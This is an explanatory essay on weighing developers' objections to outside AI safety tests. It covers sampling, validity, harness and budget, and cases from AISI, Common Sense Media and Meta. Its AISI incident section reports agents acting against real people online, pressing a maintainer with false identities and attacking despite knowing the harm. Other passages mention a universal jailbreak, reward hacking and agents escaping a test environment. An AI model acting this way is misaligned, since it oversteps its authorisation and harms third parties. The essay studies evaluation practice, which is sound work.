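# Judging developers' objections to external safety evaluations of AI systems

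## What external safety evaluations claim and what an objection can change

An external safety evaluation is a test or grading of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the company behind it, by someone other than the developer. Government institutes, university researchers, charities, start-ups and journalists produce them. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, and others for harmful conduct, such as telling a distressed user how to hurt themselves. Most people who rely on AI systems cannot test them, so the published results matter a good deal to parents, customers and regulators.

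Developers often respond to an unwelcome result by objecting that the evaluator tested the wrong thing, or tested the right thing badly. Some of these objections are correct, because every test simplifies. Evaluators also have limited information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely provide enough detail to show whether a conclusion generalises. But a correct objection can invalidate a finding, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the evaluator claimed.

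### Four kinds of evaluation

Some institutes test models with access the public does not have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines the most advanced models, often before their release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. The safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks were off, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. Private assessors can get similar access under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this access can include early versions of a model, versions with fewer protections and, for some assessors, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reviews what these assessors write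 for confidentiality and factual accuracy and approves it before publication, so the two sides may settle an objection before readers see the text.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare their scores. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, covers 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Other projects combine several tests into one number. HELM Safety averages five, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that readers commonly take the average as a measurement of model safety.

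Consumer product ratings test a product roughly as customers would use it. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at the child safety group Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. They rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the testers wrote 390 prompts for the mental health part, and that three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of these called for a crisis response. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it gets some of its money from makers of technologies it evaluates.

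Scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grade companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence included company documents, research papers, benchmark results and survey answers. Objecting to the prompts used in a test hardly changes such a grade, but a company might change it by disputing how much weight a reviewer gave to a missing whistleblowing policy.

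### What a score stands for

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales. A ruler measures length in definite units, whereas a safety benchmark indirectly measures an abstract property that has no unit. Researchers call this property the construct.

In an invented example, a charity holds 200 test conversations with an AI assistant. In each one, a tester plays a user who mentions self-harm. The assistant gives dangerous advice in 12 of them, so the score is 6%. The construct the score is meant to measure is something like the assistant's tendency to give dangerous advice to people at risk, which nobody has observed directly.

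A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result. The charity could hold another 200 conversations and count again, or give the same transcripts to a second grader and see whether the two graders agree. Some variation is inevitable. With 12 hits in 200 conversations, the usual statistical margin runs from about 3.5% to 10%, assuming the conversations are a random sample.

Validity is harder to achieve. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a perfectly repeatable test can fail to do this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that counts a reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Two graders would always agree on the result, but the resulting number would have nothing to do with safety.

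Nobody can look up the true value of a construct, so evidence of validity has to be indirect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several things to check. The test should cover the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to measure. The charity's scripts would fall short if they all concerned overdoses and none concerned starvation. The score should agree with an outside measure, such as clinicians' judgements of real conversations. It should also correlate with tests of related things and not with tests of unrelated ones. The charity would have reason to doubt the score's validity if the assistants that scored worst were simply the ones that wrote the longest replies.

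Bias is error that tends in one direction. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. For example, a grader who reads every mention of a medicine as dangerous advice will overstate the rate of such advice just as much with 20,000 conversations as with 200.

### The links of a finding

Getting from 12 transcripts to a headline such as "Assistant endangers people at risk" takes several steps, and any of them can fail even if the others are sound.

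1. The system tested. The charity talked to a particular version of the assistant, on a particular type of account, with particular safeguards around it.
2. The situations. Its testers wrote 200 conversations out of all those that real users might have.
3. The construct. The charity took dangerous replies in these conversations as the sign of a wider tendency.
4. The grading. A person or a program read each reply and marked it dangerous or safe.
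5. The standard of harm. Someone had to decide what "dangerous" means, for instance whether naming a method in the course of a warning counts.
6. The conclusion. The charity moved from the marks to a judgement about the product.

An evaluation's standard of harm is separate from its grading. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion for success from the human or automated judge that applies it. A poor criterion calls for a debate about what counts as harm, even if the judge applies it flawlessly, while a good criterion applied badly calls for a better judge. The debate about harm may not end in agreement. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites an examination of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their item labels, and links this uncertainty to the fact that harm depends on context and values.

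The steps also compound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which benchmark makers first turn safety into a set of prompts or scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Of the benchmarks it surveyed, 68% use single exchanges, though many people use AI systems in long conversations. Such a test could have excellent grading and still have a weak second link.

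For the last link, it helps to separate what a source directly measures from what its authors infer, as *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) does in its survey of 373 studies. The charity measured 12 of 200. Everything beyond that is inference, possibly very good inference, and most objections concern it.

### Four kinds of claim

The same 12 transcripts can support different claims, and those claims need different evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one, those percentages describe the trial. Saying that the new treatment works better for patients in general is an inference, while calling it superior is an evaluation that also depends on side effects and cost.

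The most modest claim about the assistant is that it can give dangerous advice. Supporting this claim takes only one genuine transcript from the named system, containing a reply that a competent reader would call dangerous. The other 199 conversations are just part of the search for that reply. Much red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, aims only to show that such behaviour is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this "existence proof" work from their criticism because it doesn't try to measure anything. A test of this size cannot show that the assistant is incapable of giving dangerous advice. Two hundred safe replies would show only that the behaviour was not common in those conversations.

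A claim about a rate needs much more support. "The assistant gives dangerous advice 6% of the time" is incomplete until the charity says 6% of what. If it means all conversations in which a real user mentions self-harm, the testers need enough test conversations that resemble those real ones, and the grader's mistakes must be few or at least known. If the testers wrote the hardest scripts they could think of, 6% is only the rate on hard scripts.

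Suppose next that the charity puts the same scripts to a rival assistant and gets dangerous advice in 4 of 200. The charity can say that one assistant is worse than the other without knowing how often either fails in daily life, provided it tested both in the same situations, with comparable account settings and the same number of tries. The number of tries matters because a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with 98% probability, as Chouldechova and colleagues calculate. They also show a published comparison that set a best-of-392 figure against a single attempt.

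The grader also has to make each type of error at the same rate on both systems. Equal overall accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader catches 90% of one system's real failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies, but catches 76% of the other's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies. Even if the charity's two assistants were equally safe, a gap as wide as 12 against 4 would turn up by chance roughly one time in twenty.

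The last kind of claim is that the assistant breaches a standard, and the evidence needed depends on how the standard is worded. If the developer has promised that the assistant never gives such advice, one reliable transcript is enough to show a breach. If the standard allows failure in up to 1% of conversations, the charity needs a rate, and 12 of 200 is clearly above the limit if the sample is sound. If the limit is 5%, the same result doesn't establish a breach, because its margin of error extends down to about 3.5%. The Youth AI Safety Institute set a threshold of 95% for the severe harms it treats as red lines, and ChatGPT fell below it on three of five. A reader can accept those scores and still question the choice of 95%.

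### What an objection does to a finding

Imagine that the assistant's developer replies to the charity, and that whatever it says is true.

The developer might reply that the charity never tested the assistant, because the testers used a third-party app with a similar name that runs on another company's model. This objection rules out all 12 transcripts as evidence about the assistant, so they no longer support even the modest claim that the assistant can give dangerous advice. An objection must rule out all 12 replies to defeat that claim, because one valid example is enough to support it.

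Or the developer might point out that all 12 dangerous replies came late in long conversations. That is a fair correction and narrows the finding to long conversations, but it can also make the failure rate higher. If 50 of the 200 conversations were long, the assistant failed in 24% of those, compared with 6% of all 200. It failed in none of the 150 short ones, though that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports a narrowing objection from OpenAI to Common Sense Media's test, that parents receive no alerts until their account has been linked to the teenager's for three hours. Common Sense Media answered that this applied to only some of its test accounts. Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by stating the limits themselves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit assumptions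 and conditions of validity.

Some objections change the reported rate without refuting the main claim. Suppose the developer shows that the grader misread three of the 12 replies marked dangerous, which in fact warned the user and gave a crisis line. The rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, but the other nine replies still support the claim that the system can give dangerous advice. The developer had an incentive to reread only the replies marked dangerous, and rereading those can lower the rate but not raise it. If a second grader rereads the 188 replies marked safe and finds five dangerous ones, the count rises to 14 and the rate to 7%.

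Finally, the developer might say that the assistant answered safely in 94% of the conversations. This is true but changes nothing, because it restates the charity's finding that the assistant did not answer safely in the other 6%.

The most common complaint is probably that the test conversations are unrepresentative. Its force depends on the kind of claim the evaluation makes, so readers need to identify that first. The complaint can invalidate a claim about a rate. If the testers pushed the assistant much harder than real users do, the 6% figure is a poor guide to how often real users get dangerous advice. The complaint doesn't weaken a claim that the assistant can give such advice, because the assistant did give it, even if the conversation was unusual. It may weaken a comparison between two assistants, depending on whether the flaw affects both equally and cancels out or affects one more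 than the other.

The complaint can make a "can happen" claim less important. A failure that only appears after forty minutes of expert trickery should worry parents less than one that appears when a teenager types a plain question. But even a rare failure can affect many people if the assistant has enough users. Suppose the charity's scripts were ten times as likely as real conversations to draw out dangerous advice, so the real rate is 0.6%. If 10,000 people mention self-harm to the assistant in a week, about 60 of them get dangerous advice.

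### The direction of error

A flaw that biases a test makes the assistant look either worse or better than it is. It looks worse if the charity left out a filter that real users have. Scripts harsher than real life also make a measured failure rate too high. The assistant looks better than it is if the testers stopped after one exchange when the trouble starts after the twentieth, if the grader misses advice in veiled language, or if the assistant recognises the test and behaves more carefully than usual. A small sample makes the result less certain without biasing it in either direction.

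A developer can therefore raise a correct objection that works against it. For example, it might rightly object that the charity tested only single exchanges, which is not how people talk to its product, but testing longer conversations might well raise the rate. For any flaw, it is useful to ask which way the number would move if the evaluator fixed it. An objection that doesn't establish the direction shows only that the number is uncertain.

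A single test can understate a model's ability in some ways and overstate it in others. AISI's report on Zero Energy calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) supports this, reporting that a larger budget, human steering or a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries) could all improve the models' performance. But it also lists conditions that made the task easier: no human defenders, one of the standard Windows protections switched off, and a router fault that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI said that the fault started the models from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve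 hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and it plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network next time.

Whether the result is a floor depends on the claim. "Floor" seems a fair description of what the models can do from that starting point on that network, since they succeeded and might have succeeded faster with more help. But for the claim that they could break into a well-defended company from outside, the router fault and the missing defenders tend to make the result an overestimate, and we can't tell from this test alone whether those errors are larger than the ones that make it an underestimate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction. Its deputy technology chief called the result a significant step up but cautioned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

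### Whether an objection is correct, and what it is for

An objection raises two separate questions. The first is whether it is correct, which depends on transcripts, settings, grading rules and arithmetic. The second is whether the developer is using it to get the finding right or to get it dismissed. In the invented case, either a correct or an incorrect objection could serve either purpose.

| | Aim: correct the finding | Aim: dismiss the finding |
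|---|---|---|
| The objection is correct | "The grader misread three of the 12 replies. Here are the transcripts. The other nine are real and we are working on them." | "The grader misread three of the 12 replies, so nobody should rely on this report." |
| The objection is mistaken | "We think you tested last year's version. Can you check?" The charity's records show the current version, and the developer drops the point. | "They tested last year's version." The developer goes on repeating this after the charity has published its records. |

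The top right cell causes the most confusion. Readers who check the statement about the grader will find that it is true, which makes the conclusion seem more credible even though it does not follow. The bottom left cell is an example of a mistaken objection. Such objections are often honest mistakes by people who know their product better than they know the charity's test.

Whether an objection is correct is a separate question from whether the company is acting in good faith, but people confuse the two. Some assume that an objection from a company with money at stake must be wrong, while others assume that a company that turns out to be right about the details must be acting in good faith. Brundage and colleagues separate these questions in their proposals for auditing, which say that companies should get structured opportunities to correct factual errors and that auditors should be protected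 from undue influence over their conclusions.

Evaluators' responses to objections have to meet the same test. The charity may be right that the developer is only protecting its reputation, but the grader still misread three replies, and the rate remains 4.5% unless rereading the other 188 replies changes it.

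## Checking whether the right system was tested

A developer who replies "that is not our product" is objecting that the evaluator tested the wrong system. The reply is literally true of many tests, because companies add filters, account rules and tools to a model to make a product, and they change these often. But the objection matters only if the difference between the tested configuration and the product affects the evaluator's claim.

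### What makes up a configuration

| Part | What to look for | When a difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model version and the date of the test | The claim is about the product as it is now, and the developer has updated it since |
| Account type | Adult, teenager, child or business; signed in or not | The claim is about a group of users who have a different kind of account |
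| Settings | Web access, memory, reasoning level, parental controls | The claim is about default use, and the testers changed the defaults |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | The claim is about what the public can get the product to do |
| Harness | The tools, memory and retries available to the model | The claim is about the most the model can do |
| Budget | Time, tries and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | The claim is about the most the model can do, or compares two models |

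Different versions of a model can share the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's test of a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a month after the model's launch. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated network that no model had completed before. An accurate report on the first version was out of date within weeks, although the name had not changed.

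Two names can also refer to one model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do work that the generally available Fable 5.1 blocks. A test of Mythos 5.1 would be good evidence of what Fable 5.1 could do if someone got past its safeguards, but poor evidence of how it responds to members of the public who don't try to bypass them.

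Suppose the charity used adult accounts for its 200 self-harm conversations, and the developer objects that teenagers' accounts have an extra filter. If the charity wrote about users in general, the objection barely weakens its finding. If it wrote that the assistant endangers teenagers, it has to repeat the test on teenagers' accounts, because nobody yet knows how many of the 12 dangerous replies the filter would have stopped.

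### The AISI tests and the companies' replies

In August 2026 AISI published its *Incident Report* on a cyber test that had gone wrong. AISI had asked AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The report covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of them an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions by AISI's count. In the most serious case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

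Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such action in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the test did not represent their products. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Anthropic said that the test did not reflect its standard production models and that the normal safeguards were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

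These replies were accurate, but AISI had already published the same information. AISI states that it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking work. It chose these conditions to find out the most the models could do, and it states that they do not reflect how companies offer such models to the public.

The replies also did not identify a departure from normal practice. Anthropic later described running without these safeguards as "standard for cybersecurity evaluations" in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 ran without them intentionally, for evaluation.

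AISI admitted to faults in the test, and these are better grounds for an objection than the missing safeguards. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. In its account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

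Experts differ on how much of the behaviour these faults explain. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks describing the agents as "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

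The test conditions clearly contributed, because the agents could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. But the conditions don't explain everything. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, and 112 runs stayed within bounds even though the agents had internet access and the classifiers were off.

### What the reply rules out and what it leaves standing

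The reply refutes the claim that people who use Claude or ChatGPT in the ordinary way encounter agents that behave like this. A newspaper reader might well have drawn that conclusion, but AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other contexts or outside testing.

Given the reply, nine in 43, or 21%, also cannot be used as a failure rate for a public product. The figure is doubtful even as a rate for the test conditions, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left behind. The usual margin of error is calculated as if the runs were independent, so it would make the figure look more certain than it is.

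Switching off the classifiers matters less for the comparison between models, since AISI did so for all of them. But the five models with no recorded action averaged only about nine runs each. Even if the runs had been independent, a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have about a one in eight chance of taking no such action in nine runs.

Anthropic later produced stronger evidence that the model made a difference. It restarted the task from a particular point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies only to agents that have already reached that point, so it is not the share of whole runs that would end in an attack.

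Neither company denied that the cases were genuine, so their objections don't weaken the claim that these models can act this way without instructions. Follow-up work by AISI's researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports a somewhat broader claim. They recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

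The reply also does not show whether the normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That is plausible, but a system can flag an action without blocking it. Anthropic added that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", and a filter for hacking might not catch an agent that oversteps its authority during another kind of task. The direct test is to rerun the simulated version with the release safeguards on and count the attacks that get through.

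It is also unclear what "production" means for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. If so, "the safeguards were off" describes a large difference from what a Fable 5 customer gets, but perhaps a much smaller one from what an invited partner gets. AISI did say that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, so some difference remains.

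Finally, the configuration made no difference to the maintainer, who was not using either company's product. A system that is not in production can still do harm. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into a platform for sharing AI models, also came from a non-public test configuration. Anthropic's models compromised three organisations' systems during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

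### Harness, budget and the most a model can do

Developers also make the opposite objection, that the evaluator's configuration made the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) turns this objection into advice for evaluators. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each.

To test a claim about capability, the evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and run every model in the same harness or small set of harnesses, chosen in advance. To test a claim about safeguards, the evaluator should attack them as strongly as the relevant adversary could, and report which safeguards were on.

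The same configuration can therefore be suitable for testing one claim but not another. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, which makes sense in a capability test because refusals could otherwise hide what the model can do. A test with the classifiers off would not show whether they work.

Harnesses greatly affect performance on long tasks because these tasks produce more text than a model can process at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model keeps what it needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks with compaction than without it. An evaluator who left compaction out would be testing the model under a limitation that real users can avoid.

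A good harness can also strengthen an attack on safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that works on many forbidden requests. They then built a harness that applied the pattern automatically from one turn to the next. Testers who typed each request by hand might have overestimated the safeguards.

The token budget also affects how well a model performs. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps on the small budget would complete about 16 on the large one. AISI capped another set of tests at 2.5 million tokens, which Shah says makes models easier to compare but understates what they can achieve.

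However, several smaller attempts are sometimes a better use of money than one large attempt. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20% of the time with 10 million tokens, and a 59% improvement raises this to about 32% with 100 million. Ten attempts at the smaller budget also use 100 million tokens, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. An evaluator who reports only the 20% would understate the threat from attackers who can make repeated attempts. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost per success.

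Readers have one reason to trust this advice even though it comes from a company whose models are under test. A company that wanted its models to look harmless would not ask evaluators to try harder to draw out dangerous abilities. The complaint that a test was too weak can cast doubt on a reassuring result but not on an alarming one.

OpenAI also warns that evaluations can overstate a model's abilities. It cites an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, an independent testing organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. METR's first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 once METR excluded successes the model achieved by exploiting loopholes.

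A developer's objection that a test understated its model's capability is weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears, because capability also sells products. A company whose model loses to a rival's in a published comparison has a commercial reason to say that the evaluator used the wrong harness. And since performance may keep rising with budget, a developer can almost always say that a larger budget would have produced a better result. It is more useful to ask whether a capable user would plausibly use a budget that large. OpenAI itself notes that testing with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

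OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own tool for coding agents. The request is reasonable because customers use Codex, so a test without it could miss what they can do with the models, and because evaluators remain free to add other harnesses.

OpenAI suggests that an open-source harness, such as its own Codex, could serve as the shared set-up in tests of coding agents. Using the same harness doesn't necessarily make a comparison between companies fair, because a model may do best in the tool its own developer built. OpenAI also acknowledges that changing the harness can change a score, and describes a case in which evaluators switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. When comparing companies, it would be safer to run every model in at least two harnesses, including one from neither company, and check whether the ranking holds.

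The guidance does not settle the dispute over AISI's August report. OpenAI says in a footnote that the guidance does not try to resolve how outsiders should test misalignment or propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The Mythos 5 findings that attracted the most attention concern the agent's conduct. A stronger harness might make such conduct more common by letting the agent pursue more routes, or less common by helping it find a legitimate solution sooner.

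### Accounts for children

With consumer products, the dispute is more often about which accounts and features were tested. In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated the versions of Google's Gemini assistant for children under 13 and for teenagers as high risk. Google replied that the group seemed to have tested features that might not be available to minors, but said it could not be sure because it did not have the test questions. Google also admitted that some of Gemini's responses had not worked as intended.

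The first part of this reply was reasonable, though Google raised it only as a possibility. If minors could not use a feature, results from that feature don't belong in a rating of what minors face. But Google would have had to show which results those were, and the rest would still have been valid. Google's admission about faulty responses is also a reason not to dismiss the whole assessment. Unless all of those responses came from features closed to minors, the claim that Gemini could respond badly to a minor still holds.

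The July 2026 dispute concerned Google's AI in Search, which Common Sense Media tested with accounts set to ages 11 and 15. Google divides its child and teenage versions of Gemini at 13, between those two ages. Using these accounts addresses much of the 2025 objection in advance. If a feature appears on a correctly configured account for an 11-year-old, Google has made it available to that account, regardless of its stated policy.

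Any complaint that minors could not use the tested features would therefore repeat the 2025 objection, but would need more evidence this time. Google would have to show that the age setting had not taken effect or that the testers had stopped using the account during the test. The second is plausible because people can use a search engine without signing in. Even then, the result might be relevant to children, who can also search while signed out, but it would no longer measure the protections on a child's account.

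A complaint about the wording of the searches would be new, but it would concern the test situations and not the system tested.

### Who holds the records

The evidence needed to settle these disputes is usually split between the evaluator and the developer, so each can make claims that the other cannot check. The evaluator has the prompts, the transcripts and the settings of its harness. The developer knows which model version answered, which safeguards were active and how its systems classified the account.

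AISI and the two companies did not dispute the basic facts because both sides knew the classifiers were off. But a source told Axios that the parties had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the two sides had different expectations of how the tests with internet access would run. A written list of the configuration, agreed before the test, would have given both sides the same record. OpenAI has since said it will review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

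A developer that holds the records may not have read them properly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real systems during tests, and reported three incidents. While collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. METR's involvement led to a correction before METR had published anything about the missed transcripts.

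Developers also decide which configurations outsiders can test. As eWeek reports, Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model. When a developer withholds a configuration and then objects that the evaluator tested a different one, the objection may still be correct, but the developer could have prevented the problem.

Testers of consumer products can record the date, the app version and the account's age setting without the developer's help, and they can film the screen from sign-in onwards. If they also give the developer the account names and times, it can look up which version and features produced each reply. The developer can then list the specific results it disputes instead of saying that what was tested "may not have been available to minors". Whether evaluators should also publish their questions is a separate decision, because publishing them could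 spoil the test for later use.

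## Checking whether the test situations resemble real use

A developer who calls a test contrived may mean that real users almost never do what the testers did, so the behaviour is rare. Usage records can show whether this is so. The developer may instead mean that the model misbehaved only because the situation was artificial, so the behaviour might never occur outside a test. Checking this requires running the test again in a more realistic form.

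### Meta's reply to the Wall Street Journal

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp would hold sexual conversations with children. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), available in full in the AI Incident Database, describes hundreds of test conversations over several months. The Journal ran some of them from Instagram accounts with a registered age of 13, and some testers began by stating their age and school grade.

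*Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) points out that Meta did not deny the behaviour. Instead, a spokesman called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who want to spend hours manipulating the products. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. The figure was Meta's own approximation, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Dataconomy (2025) reports that it covered both Meta AI, the company's assistant, and AI Studio, where users build their own chatbots.

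This reply is partly fair. The testers were looking for a problem and steered towards it, so their conversations can't show how often teenagers run into sexual content. But the Journal's main claim was that the bots "will engage in" sexual conversations with minors, and a few genuine transcripts are enough to support that.

The part about hours of manipulation is weaker. The bots often refused or changed the subject, for example by suggesting building a snowman, but the Journal found that testers could regularly get past this by asking to return to the earlier scene. A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who said they were 13. The Journal also reports that people mainly used Meta's AI personas for companionship, often with romantic overtones. A teenager could plausibly reach these conversations without special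 skill.

### What 0.02% leaves out

A share of 0.02% is one response in 5,000, but nobody can convert that into a number of incidents without the total number of responses. If Meta's bots sent 100 million responses to under-18s in those 30 days, 20,000 of them contained sexual content. The 100 million is hypothetical but plausible. According to a letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), nearly a billion people were using Meta AI every month. If one in a hundred of them was under 18 and each of those received ten responses, the total would be about 100 million.

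The share of responses with sexual content also differs from the share of teenagers who received it. Suppose the 100 million responses went to a million teenagers, 100 each, and every teenager who got sexual content got ten such responses. Then 2,000 teenagers, or 0.2%, were affected, which is ten times the share of responses.

The more serious problem is that the 0.02% combines how often minors steer conversations towards sex with how the bot responds when they do. A bot with no protection at all would produce sexual content in 0.02% of its responses if teenagers asked for it in 0.02% of their messages. A bot that refused 99% of such requests would reach the same figure if teenagers made them in 2% of their messages. The Journal tested how the bots respond, so Meta's figure could be exactly right without contradicting the Journal's findings.

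It is also unclear what Meta counted. The figure overstates the problem if "sexual content" included factual answers about contraception, and understates it if the count left out teenagers who had signed up with a false adult age. If even some of the responses were role-play, the use was not hypothetical. Meta could have made a much stronger case by publishing the total, its definition of sexual content, the number of under-18 accounts affected and the share of sexual requests from minors that its bots refused.

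### What Meta changed and what came out later

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply limited explicit audio in celebrities' voices. The version for teenagers' accounts refused to go beyond kissing. But in the Journal's last tests before publication, Meta AI still often allowed sexual fantasies involving a user who said they were underage. The changes suggest that Meta took the behaviour seriously, but they don't prove that the objection was wrong, because a careful company may fix a failure it believes to be rare.

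In August 2025 Horwitz, who had written the Journal article and was now at Reuters, reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of chatbot rules that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the 200-page document called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them, and said the passages had not complied with its broader policies.

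The document weakens Meta's April objection, but only for some of the conversations. Meta's written standards permitted bots to flirt with children, so that behaviour can't have been purely a product of manipulative testing. But the standards prohibited describing sexual actions to a child in role-play, so the most graphic scenes in the Journal's tests broke Meta's rules. The document doesn't show how much effort it took to produce those scenes, or how often either kind of conversation happened.

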